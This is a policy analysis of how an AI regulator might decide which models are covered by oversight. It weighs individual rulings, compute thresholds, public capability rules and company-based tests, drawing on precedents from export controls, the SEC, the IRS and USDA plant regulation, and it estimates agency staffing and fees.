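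A company can most easily leave out a fact when the agency doesn't ask for it. Commerce's rules required exporters to give precise technical specifications but not to say whether the item was originally developed for military use, which officials sometimes needed to know to decide whether to consult State. A company could omit this without lying, so GAO recommended that Commerce consider asking for it.

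A developer could do the same with test results. If a model succeeds on half of all tasks, and its developer runs a 200-task test ten times and reports only the lowest score, luck alone will make the model look about 5 percentage points weaker than it is, even though every number in the application is accurate. The agency should ask for all the results, with the dates and settings, and revoke the ruling if the developer held any back.

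### Redesigning the product

Nvidia has already redesigned an AI chip so that it fell outside US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a performance threshold and a data-transfer speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing performance but a transfer speed of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later Commerce dropped transfer speed from the test, which brought the A800 under the controls.

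The American framework for AI models gives developers a different way to avoid oversight, because it leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, defended the omission, arguing that voluntary cooperation before release was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the omission could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

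The exemption is documented, but we can only predict how it will affect developers' choices. A company that earns billions by selling access to a closed model is unlikely to give the model away to avoid a 30-day voluntary review. The exemption could matter more to a smaller company that is undecided between an open and a closed release. Developers also need to know the exemption's wording to plan around it, and the White House has shown the framework only to selected companies.

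Some developers will also predictably train just below a compute threshold. A developer planning a model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold, could cut its training data by 36%. This would reduce the total to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would stay under the threshold even if the true figure were 30% higher. The developer could then recover some of the lost ability by distilling a larger model, whose training compute the EU doesn't count. The Commission could still bring the resulting model under oversight by designating it. California's law gives regulators no similar power, so a developer could avoid oversight under that law by staying below its threshold.

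Regulators could look for signs that developers are avoiding the threshold by comparing the number of models just below it with the number just above it. Finding many more just below would suggest avoidance, though with only a few dozen models the pattern could be due to chance.

A developer could also stay below a compute threshold by splitting the work. It might train one model for language and another for code, each with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and sell them as one product. Each model would be below the EU's threshold, even though their combined compute exceeds it. Or the developer might arrange for a separate company to do the later training, since the EU normally ignores another company's modification if it uses less than a third of the original compute. An agency could deal with both by assessing models together when their developers plan to use them together, and by treating companies under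 common control as one developer.

Renaming a model shouldn't change the answer in the EU, where all versions from the same main training run count as one model whatever their developer calls them. A developer with a favourable ruling may gain more by keeping the old name. If rulings identified models only by name, one that officials made about the weaker version of Mythos Preview could have covered the stronger version too.

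### When redesign and rivalry help

A threshold is meant to cause some redesign. If a developer leaves hacking exercises out of the training data and the model becomes worse at breaking into computers, the public is safer and the developer deserves lighter oversight. Biotechnology companies have done something similar by designing crops without the genetic material that would have triggered federal review. But a developer that cuts its compute by a third and still produces a model that is just as good at hacking has only avoided the rule. Regulators should ask whether the redesign reduced the danger. They can find out by testing the model, including after enough further training to check that the missing skill doesn't quickly return.

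Competition between authorities can also be useful. State corrected Commerce's classification of the explosive detectors, and the European Commission overturned a tax advantage that Ireland wanted to keep. In its reply to the auditors, the Commission argued that customs rulings bring disagreements between countries into the open, where officials can settle them. When Commerce and Defense both advised State on who should control a product, they disagreed 35% of the time, so one department alone would probably have missed some good arguments.

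The corrections were slow, though. Disagreement between the two departments added a median of 51 days to State's decisions, and Hungary and Belgium took almost a year to discuss one conflict over customs rulings. An AI agency could get most of the benefit with less delay by having one office answer every request and giving a second office two weeks to object before the answer becomes final. Developers would have nobody else to ask, and the second office could still catch the first office's mistakes.

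## How many determinations can an agency make?

An office that answers every request needs enough staff to keep up. If it falls behind, it may stop answering, as Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff did with one kind of no-action request in November 2025.

### When the SEC stopped answering

Shareholders of American companies can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. The company has to include a proposal in the materials it sends to shareholders unless an exception applies, and companies that wanted to leave one out used to ask SEC staff for a no-action letter. On 17 November 2025, the staff announced that they would not answer most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. The SEC (2025) cited the recent government shutdown, a large volume of company filings that needed prompt attention, and existing guidance. Commissioner Crenshaw (2025) questioned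 the explanation about resources. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) pointed out that the change also applied to companies that had asked before October and were still waiting.

The staff made one exception, for requests arguing that a proposal was improper under state law, but received no such requests. In place of a substantive answer, they also offered to reply that they did not object to a company leaving a proposal out if the company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for doing so. The staff would rely entirely on the company's word.

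Companies challenged 30% of shareholder proposals, down from 39% the year before, although some observers had expected them to exclude proposals freely. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), which reported these figures, counted 227 requests, compared with 355 in 2025. Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* attributes the fall to companies' reluctance to act without the SEC's backing. Shareholders also filed fewer proposals, but the Society estimates that decline at only about 16%, so it can't explain the whole drop.

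Companies excluded 174 proposals, or about 77% of those they challenged, compared with 54% in 2025. As a share of all proposals, exclusions barely changed, at roughly 23% and 21%.

Shareholders who objected now had to go to court. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) reports five lawsuits in a month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. New York City's pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce diversity data, and AT&T agreed to include it less than a week later, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Pension Funds and AT&T Reach Settlement for Unlawful Exclusion*. Fenwick's *Six Companies Sued for Excluding Shareholder Proposals from 2026 Proxy Materials* (2026) reports that there had been six suits by April and that Axon had also settled.

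Proposals on new subjects, such as immigration policy, had particular trouble, according to Mondaq's *Shareholder Rights Group Report Recaps 2026 Shareholder Proposal Season*. The SEC could point to decades of guidance when it withdrew, but that guidance is least helpful on a subject the staff have never considered. An AI agency that stopped answering would leave developers with very little guidance on any subject.

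The withdrawal was meant to last one season. In August 2026 the staff extended it indefinitely, dropped the exception and stopped sending even the letters based on a company's own assurances. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) explains that the staff wanted to concentrate on reviewing company filings, including reviews required by law.

### Forty years of tax rulings

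The IRS still answers requests for letter rulings, but the decline that Givati described has continued. It issued 3,920 rulings in 1989 and 1,436 in 2007. In 2020, a pandemic year, it issued 777, according to Cauble's *Questions the IRS Will Not Answer* (2022).

Meanwhile, the fee rose from $10,000 in 2007 to $28,300 in 2015, according to Mondaq, and it is now $43,700. The IRS raised it by 26.7% in 2021, partly because it was issuing fewer rulings. The IRS's *Counsel Statement and Invitation for Public Comment on PLR User Fee Increase* (2021) concedes that earlier increases may partly explain the drop in requests. Higher fees may therefore be discouraging requests, which raises the cost of each remaining ruling and pushes fees up again.

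Fees can't be the only explanation, because the number of rulings held roughly steady from 1993 to 2006 while the fee was rising. The IRS has also stopped ruling on many topics. Cauble counted 141 on which it would not rule and another 63 on which it ordinarily would not. Many of them depend heavily on the facts of each case, which take officials a long time to examine. She argues that people most need individual answers on these fact-heavy topics, since general guidance can't settle them. Whether a particular AI model meets a capability test is the same kind of question.

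Delay also discourages people from requesting rulings. TIGTA's *Chief Counsel Can Take Actions to Improve the Timeliness* (2010), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, examined 65 rulings completed between 2007 and 2009. IRS lawyers missed their internal target of 120 days in 50 cases. Fifteen cases took more than 180 days, including one that took almost ten years. The auditors couldn't find out why those 15 were so late because the files were incomplete. Bloomberg Tax's *Bar Group Urges IRS to Resume ‘Significant Issue’ Letter Rulings* (2026) reported that the New York State Bar Association had told the IRS that companies were reluctant to request rulings on reorganisations, partly because they feared a longer wait.

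The slowest answers concern the prices that related companies in different countries charge each other. A company can negotiate an advance agreement with the IRS on how to set these prices. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* shows that the IRS completed 144 agreements that year, after an average of 44 months each. It had 632 requests pending, more than four years' work at that rate. Companies accept the wait because an agreement covers seven tax years on average. An AI developer that waited 44 months for an answer would probably have stopped selling the model by then.

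IRS managers told the inspector general that letter rulings had no priority over other cases. The managers' lawyers must also represent the IRS in court, and about 80% of the cases they closed in 2025 concerned enforcement and litigation. At both the IRS and the SEC, answering questions in advance competed with work that had firmer legal deadlines. Coverage determinations under Executive Order 14409 will probably face the same competition, because the order relies on existing budgets and sets no deadline for an answer.

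### How many models there will be

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will pass various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total computing used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They also assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

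To divide the training compute among models, they assumed that the largest model each year would usually take between 5% and 50% of it. They based the sizes of the others on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the compute. They ran a simulation 1,000 times, each time picking models at random within each size range until the compute ran out. The table gives the median results, followed in brackets by the range that contained 90% of the runs.

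| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The method reproduces the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fairly well, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning built the method from data that included those years. Later figures are a better test. Kumar and Manning predicted between 32 and 64 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025, and Sexton's figure of at least 30 by June of that year is consistent with this.

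The forecast may overstate the number of models that regulators will have to deal with, because it includes models that developers may never offer in Europe or the United States and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. It may also understate the number, because the underlying database lists only notable models and the forecast leaves out versions that other companies have modified.

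An agency's yearly workload depends on how many new models appear, not on the running total. At the EU's threshold, the median forecast implies about 40 new models in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The agency won't need to decide on all of them, because some developers will accept that their models are covered. If a threshold instead moves with the largest model, the number of new models above it stays at around 15 a year.

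### Eight analysts or thirty-nine

Suppose an agency receives 60 requests a year and each takes six analyst-weeks, meaning six weeks of one person's full-time work. An analyst works 46 weeks a year after holidays and training. The agency needs

60 × 6 ÷ 46 ≈ 7.8 analysts,

or eight people. Now suppose that each model comes in five versions during the year and that every version needs a fresh answer:

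60 × 5 × 6 ÷ 46 ≈ 39 analysts.

Both cases have the same number of developers and models, so the whole difference comes from how the agency defines "the same model." That definition affects the budget more than any likely error in forecasting the number of models. With a moving threshold and 15 models a year, the agency would need two analysts to assess one version of each model and about ten to assess five versions of each.

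On these figures, the agency has almost no spare capacity. Eight analysts can handle about 61 requests a year. If 75 arrive, the agency falls behind by about 14 a year, and after two years it has 27 requests waiting. A developer that asks then will wait more than five months before anyone starts on its model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can handle doubles in less time than that. The agency could clear the backlog by hiring, but it would have to find people with skills that AI companies also want, and then train them.

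### Charging for answers

A fee can discourage frivolous requests and, if the agency is allowed to keep the money, pay for more analysts. Suppose the office costs $3 million a year and covers that by charging $50,000 for each of 60 requests. If the fee deters 20 developers, the other 40 have to pay $75,000 each, which could start the same spiral of rising fees and falling requests as at the IRS.

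Neither figure will deter a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but either might deter a small company that has modified someone else's model. Glenn Frost, an accountant quoted in the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *How IRS Fee Increases Are Hurting Tax Compliance and Administration*, said his clients find the ruling fees prohibitive because they have less money at stake. An AI agency could charge small companies less, as the IRS does.

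The agency also loses information when people stop asking for determinations. This would matter especially in a voluntary AI scheme, where officials may first learn of a model from a request.

### Deadlines and default answers

The IRS's 120-day target had little effect because nothing happened when its lawyers missed it. A deadline is stronger if the law sets a default outcome for when the agency misses it. For example, a model might count as not covered if the agency has not replied within 60 days.

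This default protects developers from delay, but an overloaded agency would clear models without reviewing them. Developers could exploit this by applying when the agency is busiest or submitting thousands of pages of evidence. Officials could also protect themselves by asking for more information on day 59, so the rule would have to limit how often they can pause the deadline this way.

The opposite default treats the model as covered until the agency decides. The EU's procedure is similar for models above its compute threshold, since developers must keep meeting their obligations while the Commission considers their arguments. This default protects the public better, but it gives the agency little reason to hurry, and the delay burdens the developer.

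An agency can set different defaults for different models. If the developer's own tests put a model far below the threshold and the agency doesn't respond, the model could be treated as not covered, though the agency could still change that answer for the future. A model near or above the threshold could be treated as covered until the agency responds. This would limit the harm from wrongly covering or wrongly exempting a model, but the developer would have to supply test results that officials could later check. The default for open models should be stricter because nobody can recall them.

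### Self-classification with audits

Some questions don't need an official answer. Since 2016, eligible savers who miss the deadline for moving retirement money between accounts have been able to certify that they qualify for more time instead of paying for a ruling (Greenleaf Trust, 2026). California's AI law also relies on developers to classify themselves.

The SEC's withdrawal suggests that companies can be careful when they have to take responsibility for a decision. But these companies knew that the shareholders whose proposals they excluded would find out and could sue. Skadden's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (2026) also warned that directors might lose votes at the next election. If an AI developer quietly decides that its model is not covered, nobody outside the company may know there is a decision to challenge. An agency would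 therefore need to require developers to register their classifications, then audit some of them.

If the agency tested 12 of 60 models a year at six weeks each, it would need fewer than two analysts. The penalty for cheating would have to be large, though. Suppose a review would cost a developer $20 million in delayed sales and the chance of an audit is one in five. The fine would have to be more than $100 million for the expected penalty to exceed the cost of the review. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies, would reach that only for a company with annual sales of roughly €3 billion or more. The agency could use smaller fines if it audited models close to the threshold more often than the rest.

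Self-classification also lacks the certainty of a ruling, since a developer acting in good faith could learn a year later that its classification was wrong. And it works only if developers know the test. They can't apply a secret threshold to their own models, so the American scheme couldn't use this method without publishing more about its test.

### Outside assessors and automated tests

Outside assessors, such as the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, could do most of the testing. If officials spent one week checking each assessor's work instead of six weeks testing the model, the agency would need about seven analysts for 300 versions. The assessors would still do the other five weeks' work, so total expert labour would not fall. Officials might also gradually lose the ability to spot a bad assessment if they no longer ran tests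 themselves.

Automated testing can reduce the total, especially for new versions of a model that analysts have already examined. Suppose analysts fully test the first version of each of the 60 models, and software runs a short check on the 240 later versions. If the check finds no important change in four out of five, analysts have to examine only 48 of them. The agency then needs

(60 + 48) × 6 ÷ 46 ≈ 14 analysts,

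instead of 39, plus a few people to maintain the tests.

Automatic testing makes the agency less able to find things it wasn't looking for. An analyst who sees a model fail because of a faulty tool can fix the tool and try again, while an automatic test may only record a low score. Developers may also work out what the test contains after enough submissions. The agency should therefore replace tasks regularly and fully examine a random sample of the versions that passed. Examining 19 of the 192 cleared versions, about one in ten, would take two or three more analysts.

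## When should a public rule replace individual rulings?

Automated tests and outside assessors reduce the agency's work on each coverage determination, but the agency still has to make every one. With a public rule, most developers could work out for themselves whether their models are covered. But the agency would have to do much more work before the first case, and that work might soon be wasted if AI changes quickly.

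### The freedom to choose

*SEC v. Chenery* left American agencies mostly free to choose between rules and individual decisions, although the Supreme Court also said they should fill gaps in the law through rules as much as possible. The Court confirmed this freedom in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), a dispute about coverage. The National Labor Relations Board had decided that 25 buyers of supplies for a factory in New York State could form a union. An appeals court had thought the Board was departing from its earlier decisions about buyers and so had to make a general rule first.

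The Supreme Court disagreed. It said the Board could announce a new principle while deciding a single case, and that buyers' duties varied so much between companies that a general rule might be of little use. The Court added that the Board wasn't imposing fines or damages on anyone who had relied on its earlier decisions, which suggests that an agency has less freedom to change its position in a ruling when doing so would punish people for past conduct.

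An agency can also issue a declaratory order, which falls between a public rule and a private letter. The Administrative Procedure Act allows such orders to "terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty" (5 U.S.C. 554(e)). The order binds the agency and the parties on the stated facts, and a court can review it. The agency can invite public comments before issuing it. In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission used a declaratory order to classify cable internet as an information service, which kept the whole industry outside the rules for telephone companies.

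Most agencies seldom use declaratory orders. Lawyers long doubted whether the provision authorizing them applied outside formal hearings, and an agency is free to refuse a request for one. In 2015 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, took the view that it does apply more broadly and recommended that agencies use the orders more. A declaratory order would work well for a question such as how to count the compute used to generate training data, because the answer affects many developers and doesn't depend on any model's test scores.

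### When a rule pays for itself

In a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow compared laws that settle the details in advance with laws that leave them until a case arises. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard. The rule takes more work to write, because someone has to study roads and accidents before choosing the number. The standard is harder to apply, because drivers, police and judges have to decide what it means each time. The more often the same question comes up, the stronger the case for a rule.

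Suppose an AI agency needs 3,000 staff-days to write a capability rule, and the rule cuts the work on each model from 30 days to 5. The rule pays for itself after

3,000 ÷ (30 − 5) = 120 cases.

The number of cases a year determines how long that takes.

| Cases a year | Time until the rule pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 15 | 8 years |
| 60 | 2 years |
| 120 | 1 year |
| 300 | About 5 months |

If the agency has to rewrite the whole rule every year, it needs 120 cases a year to break even. With 60 cases, it would spend 3,000 staff-days to save 1,500. But a yearly update might involve only new test tasks and a new pass mark. If that took 600 staff-days, the agency would break even at 24 cases a year.

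The break-even calculation should also include developers' time. If a request takes a developer 40 staff-days and checking a public rule takes 10, the rule saves another 30 staff-days per case and breaks even after 55 cases instead of 120. An agency that considers only its own budget will therefore write too few rules.

This calculation leaves out mistakes. A rule that gives the wrong answer for one model in fifty may still save a lot of staff time, but that doesn't justify the rule if that one model can help someone shut down a power grid.

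### The "Am I Regulated?" letters

American regulators of genetically engineered plants have tried replacing individual letters with a public rule. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, has regulated these plants since 1987. Its legal power concerns plant pests, meaning organisms that can harm plants, so it covered an engineered plant if the developer had used a plant pest to make it or if officials had reason to believe the plant was itself a pest.

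In the 1980s this covered most engineered plants, because developers usually inserted new genes using material from plant pests, such as the soil bacterium Agrobacterium. Later techniques did not require such material, and developers began asking whether their plants were covered.

APHIS answered through a voluntary process called "Am I Regulated?". The developer sent a signed letter describing the organism and how the developer had changed it, and officials replied whether it met the legal definition. In a guide, APHIS promised to reply within 120 days of a sufficiently detailed letter, except in unforeseen circumstances. The agency normally posted both letters online within a day or two of replying. Unlike the IRS, it accepts questions about hypothetical products, according to slides from APHIS (2026).

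Officials checked how the developer had made the plant but didn't test whether it would spread or harm other crops, so their reply was not a risk assessment. In this respect the process was more like checking an AI model's training compute than testing its abilities.

APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting*, a presentation from February 2026, counts 168 replies in fiscal years 2011 to 2020. About half, 85, came in 2020, when the agency was about to close the process. The average reply took 326 days in 2017 and 129 days in 2020.

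### A mushroom and a lawn grass

The best-known letter concerned a white button mushroom. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete a few base pairs from a gene that makes mushrooms turn brown. The finished mushroom contained no foreign DNA. In April 2016 APHIS replied that it did not consider the mushroom regulated. The mushroom was the first CRISPR-edited organism to get such an answer from the US government.

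Some companies designed products to fall outside the definition. Scotts, the lawn-care company, had developed a golf-course grass that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. That grass was regulated, but it still spread from test plots in Oregon. Scotts then made a glyphosate-resistant Kentucky bluegrass with genes from other plants, using a gene gun instead of a bacterium to insert the DNA. In 2011 APHIS confirmed that the new grass was not regulated.

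The definition was based on ingredients, so Scotts could change the ingredients and keep the trait that worried critics. APHIS warned in 2017 that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if their developers had not used a plant pest. The letters couldn't close this gap, because officials who applied the definition correctly had to give Scotts the answer it wanted.

### Sixteen years to write a rule

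APHIS announced in 2004 that it would reconsider its regulations. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts, the agency proposed a new rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed a second rule in January 2017 and withdrew it that November. It proposed a third in 2019 and finalized it in May 2020.

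The final rule, in the Federal Register (2020), explained that the old test reflected neither three decades of experience nor newer techniques. The new one looked at the plant's traits and exempted three groups:

- plants that a breeder could also have produced by conventional methods;
- plants with a combination of species, trait and biological mechanism that the agency had already reviewed and found to pose no plant-pest risk;
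- plants that an earlier "Am I Regulated?" letter had cleared.

Developers could decide for themselves that they were exempt, or ask for written confirmation. If no exemption applied, they could ask the agency to review whether the plant needed regulating.

Reactions to the USDA's changes were mixed. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) quotes the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, as complaining that most engineered and gene-edited plants "now will escape any oversight". A trade group for grain and feed companies worried that the lack of transparency would disrupt exports, while corn growers welcomed the changes.

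The rule didn't end the demand for letters. APHIS issued 99 confirmations in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, or about 25 a year, compared with about 9 letters a year from 2011 to 2019. Developers may have wanted something official to show investors or foreign buyers. Gene editing was also spreading, so there were probably more plants to ask about. The average reply time did fall, to 61 days by 2024. An AI agency should expect to keep some staff for individual questions even after it publishes a good rule.

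Small and medium-sized companies filed 80% of the requests for the new reviews, compared with 21% of petitions for exemption under the old system. Those petitions required extensive data, which large companies could afford more easily. Cheaper gene-editing tools probably explain some of the change, but it still gives some reason to hope that smaller AI laboratories would use a system of determinations too.

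### What the court struck down

Farm and environmental groups sued in 2021. Some of their members grew organic or non-engineered crops and feared that pollen from exempt plants would contaminate their fields. On 2 December 2024, Judge James Donato struck down the whole rule because the agency had failed to explain it adequately in two respects.

APHIS also has power over noxious weeds, and for more than a decade it had argued that it needed to use that power for engineered plants. It dropped the idea in the final rule without answering its own earlier concerns. To justify exempting plants that conventional breeding could have produced, APHIS relied on a 1989 scientific report that considered the risks of conventional breeding manageable. But a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, also in the agency's records, had concluded that it was "not scientifically justified" to assume the risks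 were acceptable. APHIS didn't mention this disagreement in the rule.

The judge did not object to the exemption for combinations the agency had already reviewed. APHIS had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained that 30 years of its own risk assessments had persuaded it otherwise. So the part of the rule based on individual decisions was easier to defend than the part based on a general assumption. The judge struck down that exemption with the rest of the rule only because APHIS hadn't explained how the court could remove one part and keep the others.

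The judge let past decisions stand because developers had already introduced plants under the rule. He wrote that undoing this seemed "an invitation to chaos". APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) confirms that responses issued before the ruling remain valid.

One lawsuit against a rule can undo many answers at once. If a court had found one of the old letters unlawful, only one developer would have lost its answer. When the judge struck down the rule, every developer planning a new plant had to go back to the 1987 test, including those whose plants qualified for the exemption the judge had found reasonable.

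### Back to letters

APHIS restarted the "Am I Regulated?" process 17 days after the judgment. In fiscal 2025 it issued 69 replies, taking an average of 28 days for each. APHIS attributes the improvement to a dedicated technical team, internal deadlines and fewer hand-offs between officials. Individual rulings can therefore be fast, at least when the question is about how someone made a product.

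The older system still repeats a lot of work. A developer whose plant is covered can petition for an exemption, but each separate insertion of DNA (a "transformation event") needs a new petition, even if the plant and the trait are the same as before. The agency completed only one petition in fiscal 2025, for an orchid. AI regulators would have a similar problem if every update to a model needed its own ruling.

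APHIS wants to let one exemption cover later insertions of the same kind. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reported that an interim final rule with several new exemptions reached the White House for review on 8 June. An interim final rule takes effect before the public can comment on it. That saves time, but APHIS has lost in court for ignoring objections and may regret not taking comments first.

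The Department of Agriculture is also considering a bigger change, which is whether engineered organisms should have separate pest rules at all. Its request for information on the question (Federal Register, 2026) received 1,153 comments. Meanwhile, APHIS's 1987 test is still in force, 22 years after the agency first set out to replace it. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a petition under the old process that the agency announced in November.

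### A public capability rule for AI

The most direct way to replace individual rulings would be to publish the whole capability test, so that developers could run it themselves. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition with the private sector and update it regularly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, developers have an incentive not to look for one. This would be especially harmful because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

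An agency can remove most of that incentive by requiring the same tests for every model above a low compute threshold and having outsiders run some of them. A developer would then gain nothing by not knowing whether its model has the tested abilities. It might still avoid investigating dangers that nobody has thought to test for, so the agency should not use a developer's voluntary research against it when deciding whether a model is covered.

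The rule would also need to keep working as models improve rapidly. It could set the pass mark relative to the leading public model, and the agency could publish the current figure every three months. Officials would still have to write harder tasks over time, but they wouldn't need to rewrite the rule each time models improved. The rule could also cover every model at or above a fixed level of ability, so that a dangerous model wouldn't leave oversight just because a rival had improved.

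### A compute rule with rulings at the margin

A second option is to use compute thresholds to decide the easy cases. A rule might cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, exclude those below 10²⁵, and have officials decide case by case for models in between. Roughly 17 new models would fall in the middle band in 2027, based on median forecasts, and two or three analysts could handle them at six weeks per model.

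However, a dangerous model may be nowhere near the middle band. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both models also improved when they had more time to think about each answer, which doesn't affect training compute.

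They also list questions that a compute rule would have to settle. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing used to run it count as training? If a covered model designs a successor that takes less computing to train, is the successor covered? American states could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not another.

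The counting questions are easier to settle. The European Commission has already answered several in its guidelines, and an American agency could answer others by declaratory order. Regulators also need the power, which the EU has, to designate small but capable models that fall below the threshold. That power helps only if they know the model exists. They could find out by requiring developers to report benchmark results for smaller models too, or by lowering the bottom of the middle band, which would mean more rulings.

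### Rulings gathered into a rule at fixed intervals

An agency could also begin with individual rulings and turn what it has learned into a rule every year or two. Kaplow noted that a standard becomes more like a rule as decisions accumulate and bind later cases. A fixed schedule would make the agency carry out this change deliberately, with public comments.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar path for safety requirements, starting with broad principles and close supervision of developers, then adding specific rules over time, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators still lack expertise. It also assumes that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. That is reasonable for safety duties, which fall on companies already known to be covered, but less so for deciding who is covered, because a small company may not know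 whether it needs a lawyer.

The plant rule's history is a good reason to doubt that any agency would keep to the timetable. APHIS took 16 years and three proposals, and by the end, a technique that barely existed at the start had become routine. AI is changing faster. At the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle grows about 34-fold in two years, so a pass mark based on the first year's rulings would be useless by the time it took effect.

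The agency can avoid this by putting only methods in the rule, such as how many tokens to allow, whether to switch off safeguards and how to treat a model assembled from several smaller ones. These should stay valid longer than any score. A smaller rule also takes less staff time. If the rule saved 25 days on each of 60 cases a year, it would save 1,500 staff-days, so revising it yearly would be worthwhile if the revision took less time than that.

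A legal deadline for writing the rule would also help, particularly if missing it had a consequence. For example, rulings on method could lose their force as precedent after two years unless the agency had put them in a rule. Developers would keep the answers they had already received, so the agency's delay wouldn't hurt them, but officials would have to answer the same questions again.

Companies choose whether to ask for a ruling, so a rule based only on their requests might fit the largest laboratories but not small developers or open models. Before writing the rule, the agency could test some models from developers that hadn't asked.

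### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the law to large AI developers as companies, which would mostly avoid the question of which models are covered. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

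They think overseeing AI developers is more like supervising banks than approving medicines. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because it can make a safe product risky overnight by managing it badly. Similarly, an AI company can create serious risks by failing to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or by letting an employee sabotage its safety systems, and no test of a finished model would detect either. Several models working together can also create risks, even if none of them would be covered alone.

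A rule based on company spending also has practical advantages. By one 2025 count, only five to ten American firms were at the frontier. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models, and officials without technical training can follow it. The FRONTIER Act already uses part of this approach by adding spending tests to a compute threshold.

But a small company can make a dangerous model, perhaps by distilling one from a larger system or finding a much cheaper way to train. A spending test would miss the model however good it was at hacking. The test would also be hard to apply to foreign companies, because an American agency usually can't inspect their accounts. Lowering the threshold would catch more small companies with dangerous models, but it would also burden many start-ups whose models are harmless, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

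Ball and Ramakrishnan's test works better with a backstop, and they don't claim that it should be the only test. A law could cover large developers automatically and let officials designate a smaller company's model if evaluations showed it was dangerous. The agency would then rule mostly on unusual cases, for which individual decisions are well suited.

A company test would also leave officials to choose which models to offer early to hospitals and banks under Executive Order 14409, and they can't tell from OpenAI's size which of its models would help. But with about ten companies, the government could test every major release and choose based on the results, without first ruling on whether each model was covered.
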